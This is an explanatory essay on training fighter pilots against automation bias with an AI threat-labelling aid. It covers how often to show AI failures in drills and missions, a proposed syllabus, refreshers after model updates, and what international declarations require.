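If a simulated AI fails only as often as the real one, pilots may meet few failures in training. For example, if 1 label in 100 is wrong and a sortie contains 20 labels, a pilot has an 82% chance of meeting no failure in one sortie and a 13% chance of meeting none in ten. If there are four equally common kinds of failure, the chance of not meeting a particular kind in ten sorties is 61%. Pilots would mostly learn that the AI is usually right, which is true but encourages the habits that make the first failure dangerous. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found more automation bias with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

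Raising the failure rate in training gives pilots more practice with failures but teaches them the wrong base rate. Suppose a pilot has practised with labels that are wrong half the time, then sees evidence that is ten times as likely when a label is wrong as when it is right. If the pilot carries over the rate from practice, they will think the label is 91% likely to be wrong. If the AI is actually right 99 times in 100, the true figure is about 9%. The pilot can make this error even if they judge the strength of the evidence correctly.

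The simplest approach is for pilots to learn to recognise failures in short drills with many errors, and to learn how much to rely on the AI in full missions with a realistic number. Instructors should tell pilots the drill's failure rate and explain that it is artificial. It is not known whether pilots can keep the two rates apart under pressure, but a squadron could test this by counting how many correct AI labels pilots reject before and after the drills.

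### A possible syllabus

The course could start with a briefing on the AI's tested accuracy in each condition, with examples. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, an experiment on finding underwater mines, showed participants examples of a mine detected, a mine missed, a false alarm and a harmless image correctly passed over. Drills would then cover each kind of failure separately, since practice with one seems to help little with another.

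| Failure | What happens in the simulator | What the pilot practises |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | The AI marks an airliner "hostile" while its civil transponder code is available | Reading the contrary evidence and saying what it is |
| Missed threat | The AI leaves a second fighter unflagged | Scanning the radar page while the AI is silent |
| Overconfident score | The AI shows 0.85 on tracks of which only 70% are hostile | Treating the score as 0.70 |
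| Deception | An instructor playing the enemy lets the AI succeed for a while, then uses a decoy | Asking for a source that the decoy cannot affect |

Pilots can't tell from a single track that the AI's scores are overconfident, but a debriefing can compare scores with outcomes across many tracks. If 20 tracks were each scored 0.85, about 17 should have been hostile, so finding only 14 would suggest overconfidence. Deception is the hardest failure to teach because instructors can rehearse only the tricks they have thought of. Patriot crews who had prepared for generic threats were unprepared for a false alarm, and training with a fixed set of decoys could leave pilots similarly unprepared for new ones.

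Full missions would come next. If 2% of the AI's labels are wrong, ten sorties with 20 labels each should contain four wrong ones. The instructor could put none in seven sorties, one in each of two others, and two in the remaining one, without telling the pilot which sorties contain errors. Some failures should come at the start and others after a long correct run, because early accuracy in the F-16 simulator may have set pilots' trust for the whole mission. A few correct labels should look odd, so that a pilot who rejects everything unusual also loses marks.

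Four AI failures in the missions are too few to grade a pilot's skill at catching them, because a pilot who normally catches 70% of wrong labels would catch all four about a quarter of the time. The drills measure skill better because they contain dozens of errors. The missions show whether the pilot still uses that skill when nothing seems wrong.

Pilots should get feedback immediately in the drills, as the French aircrew did. In the missions, they should get it at the debriefing, because they will not get feedback in combat and interruptions would warn them that something had happened.

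Pilots should also fly some sorties with the AI switched off. Flying without it would show them how accurate they are alone, which they need to know before overruling a system that may be more accurate. It would also keep their manual skills in use. Manzey and colleagues found that students whose aid carried out repairs did not improve at manual control as the other students did, although they could still diagnose faults.

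Manzey and colleagues say that habits in real workplaces form over months or years, and the same would be true of pilots' habits with a fighter's AI. The Berlin experiments lasted hours, so they are a poor guide to how often pilots need refreshers. A squadron could find out by inserting an unannounced failure every few weeks and repeating the drills when pilots begin to miss these failures.

### After a software update

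An update to the AI can immediately make a pilot's knowledge of its failures out of date. Suppose engineers run the old and new models on the same 1,000 recorded tracks, and the new one corrects 20 old errors but makes 10 new ones. The new model is better overall, but pilots have never seen those 10 errors and may still be checking for the 20 that were fixed. The refresher should use these 30 tracks, which pilots could work through in a few minutes at the pace of the French drill.

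Pilots can practise with each new version if updates come every few months. If engineers retrain the model between two flights, as they did on the F-35, there may be no time for even a short drill. Pilots could still get a briefing on which emitters' labels have changed. It might be wise to require a second source to confirm those labels until pilots have practised with the new version.

### What states have asked for

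Governments have begun to treat automation bias as a training problem. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy by October 2024. Under the declaration, as quoted by Kahn and colleagues, states should train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand what it can and cannot do, so that they can judge its use in context and reduce the risk of automation bias.

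The May 2025 provisional text from the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons contains a broader directive to "implement measures to detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias", which could include displays and procedures as well as training. Neither passage sets a standard for how well people must perform afterwards, and a state could claim to satisfy the declaration's wording with a lecture. The results of the Berlin students who had received only a warning suggest that a lecture might achieve little. Both passages also mention automation bias but not the rejection of correct advice, so a course that made pilots distrust all AI recommendations could appear to comply.

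West Point teaches all its cadets to work with AI, though they will become army officers rather than pilots. The French drill came from the research centre of the country's air force academy, with funding from France's defence innovation agency. Hurault and colleagues recommend short courses of this kind on the ground as preparation for flying with drones. They next want to test longer training and different levels of automation.
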